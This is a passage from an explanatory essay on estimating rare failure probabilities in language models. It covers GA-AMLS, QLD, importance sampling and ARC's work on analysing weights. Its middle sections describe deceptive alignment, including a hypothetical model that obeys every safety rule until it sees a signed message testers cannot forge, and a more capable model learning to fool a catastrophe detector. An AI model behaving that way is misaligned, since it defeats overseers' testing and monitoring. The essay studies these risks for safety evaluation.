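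*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* searches a model's internal activity instead of texts. Its method, GA-AMLS (Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting), addresses a test problem from Wu and Hilton's *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2025), which is to estimate how often a random input makes a small model choose a particular token as the most probable next one. The order parameter is a formula, the target token's score minus the highest score of any other token. The method does learn a statistical distribution, which it fits to the internal activity that a sample of inputs causes. Splitting then moves in stages from typical activity to activity that would produce the token.

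The tests used models with one, two and four layers, and target probabilities from one in 100,000 to one in a billion. Methods that searched for actual inputs often returned zero for the rarest tokens, a problem that GA-AMLS reduced. The main alternative to GA-AMLS, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), splits the internal activity from each input into two uncorrelated parts and recombines parts from different inputs as if they were independent, so 65,000 inputs provide about four billion combinations. QLD tended to overestimate these probabilities, especially for the rarest tokens.

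Which of these two methods is better depends on the cost of each kind of error. GA-AMLS did better on the one-layer and four-layer models, and about equally well on the two-layer model, when errors in both directions counted about the same. QLD did better under the Itakura–Saito loss, which for a true probability $p$ and an estimate $\hat p$ is

$$\frac{p}{\hat p} - \ln\frac{p}{\hat p} - 1.$$

An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, compared with 1.4 for one ten times too high. A developer who worries more about missing a danger than raising a false alarm might therefore prefer QLD, even though it is less accurate by the more balanced measure.

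Unlike SCARCE, GA-AMLS isn't confined to the routes in its data, because it can assign a probability to internal activity that no sampled input has caused. But it assumes that unseen activity follows the fitted curve. Some of its worst underestimates, particularly for inputs made of hexadecimal characters, came from a poor fit in the tails of that curve. If a rare kind of input caused activity unlike anything in the sample, the curve could give it far too little probability. GA-AMLS may also overestimate by counting activity that no real text can produce. It has so far predicted only single tokens, so nobody knows whether it would work for an agent's long run.

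### Failures that wait for a cue

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, has a more fundamental objection to sampling, which is that a model may misbehave only in response to a cue that never occurs in testing. ARC is particularly concerned about deceptive alignment, in which a model uses cues to distinguish training from real use and behaves well only in training.

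Suppose a model follows every safety rule until it reads a message signed with a certain cryptographic key. The testers don't have the key and can't practically forge the signature, so in every run they can produce, the model behaves exactly like a safe one. Direct sampling, splitting and importance sampling all calculate their estimates from such runs, so they would give this model the same failure rate as a safe one. A better order parameter wouldn't help, because nothing the testers can do brings the model any closer to the harmful act. *Discussing the application of heuristic estimators to adversarial training* describes such triggers as observations that people can recognise but can't create in a laboratory.

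Enough ordinary runs would eventually produce the script accident, but not the signed message. The model's weights must still contain whatever makes it respond to the signature, so ARC wants to estimate the probability of harm by analysing the weights directly. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* proposes a distribution of inputs wide enough to give every possible real input a nonzero probability. An analysis of the model's internals might then detect a dangerous response to an input that no sample would include.

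ARC illustrates the idea with a model that computes SHA-256, a function that scrambles its input into a 256-bit number. Finding an input that produces a chosen number is infeasible, so importance sampling fails. But anyone who knows how the function works can estimate the probability of the chosen number by treating the output as random.

ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives a second example, a catastrophe that requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Their joint probability is $10^{-18}$, far too low for direct sampling. An analyst who had found this structure could estimate each condition separately, with about three million samples in all. This estimate relies on the conditions being independent. If they shared a cause, the true probability could be far higher, as it could when testers multiplied the success rates of separate milestones.

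ARC's broader conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that for any type of network, an algorithm given a suitable explanation of the network's structure can estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as random sampling, in a similar amount of computing time. ARC expects such an algorithm to do much better than sampling on trained networks, because they contain a lot of structure. The explanation might be as large as the network and impossible for a person to understand.

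### How far the analysis of internals has come

In the first tests on language models, Wu and Hilton compared two forms of importance sampling with two methods that extrapolate from internal activity. They used eight kinds of random input, such as strings of English words or Python code, and selected 256 target tokens for each. They gave each method about as much computing time as 65,000 ordinary evaluations of the model. Both forms of importance sampling beat QLD, the better of the two extrapolation methods. The other, simpler method fitted a normal distribution to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score.

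The scoring method may have favoured importance sampling. It can't handle an estimate of zero, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted each sampling method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a tester with a new model wouldn't know. Importance sampling also has to find an input that causes the event, so the objection about unseen cues still applies despite its success on these tokens.

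ARC has since turned to simpler networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies multilayer perceptrons, a basic type of neural network, with random, untrained weights. The method starts with the known distribution of the inputs and calculates how each layer changes the averages, the correlations and, for greater accuracy, more complicated statistics. It never runs an input through the network. For a network of width $n$ and a sufficiently small error $\varepsilon$, it takes time proportional to $n/\varepsilon^2$, compared with $n^2/\varepsilon^2$ for sampling.

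On networks with four hidden layers and a width of 256, the method sometimes needed less than a hundredth of the arithmetic that sampling needed for the same accuracy. Its advantage was larger for rare events. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that the method sometimes estimated probabilities of $1/(100N)$ to within 30%, using about as much arithmetic as $N$ samples. For a million samples, that is a probability of one in 100 million. In practice, the programs often take longer than sampling because ARC hasn't optimised them for real hardware.

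These results don't yet apply to a model with a hidden cue. The method relies on the weights being random, which keeps each layer's activity close to a normal distribution, so that only small corrections matter. Training can make some large departures from that distribution important, and a learned response to the cue would be one of them. ARC suspects that the algorithm could follow these departures if it received information about where to look, updated throughout training. ARC says it is a long way from using such estimates to train the most advanced models. Its public contest with the company AIcrowd is also about random networks.

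Even a perfect estimate of this kind would depend on a definition of harm. ARC's proposed training scheme uses a catastrophe detector, which could be a group of language models that investigate each output. ARC acknowledges that a model more capable than the detector might learn to fool it.

### What sampling can still measure

The objection about unseen cues is correct, but many failures don't need an unusual cue. A storage agent can lose its safety rule during an ordinary job because of a few unlucky token draws in a summary. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* argues that tests that only look for dangerous inputs miss this randomness in a model's output. Sampling can measure such failures because repeated runs of ordinary jobs eventually produce them.

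Analysing the internals is also much further from practical use for long agent runs. It requires a formal description of the inputs and of what counts as a loss, and Wu and colleagues give board games, formal mathematics and simulated physical environments as suitable cases. Nobody has such a description of the web pages, colleagues and failing disks an agent encounters, but a test environment can generate examples of them. An estimate of 11 in a million for the storage agent would be correct for the jobs in the test, even if the model would also obey a signed message that appears in none of them.
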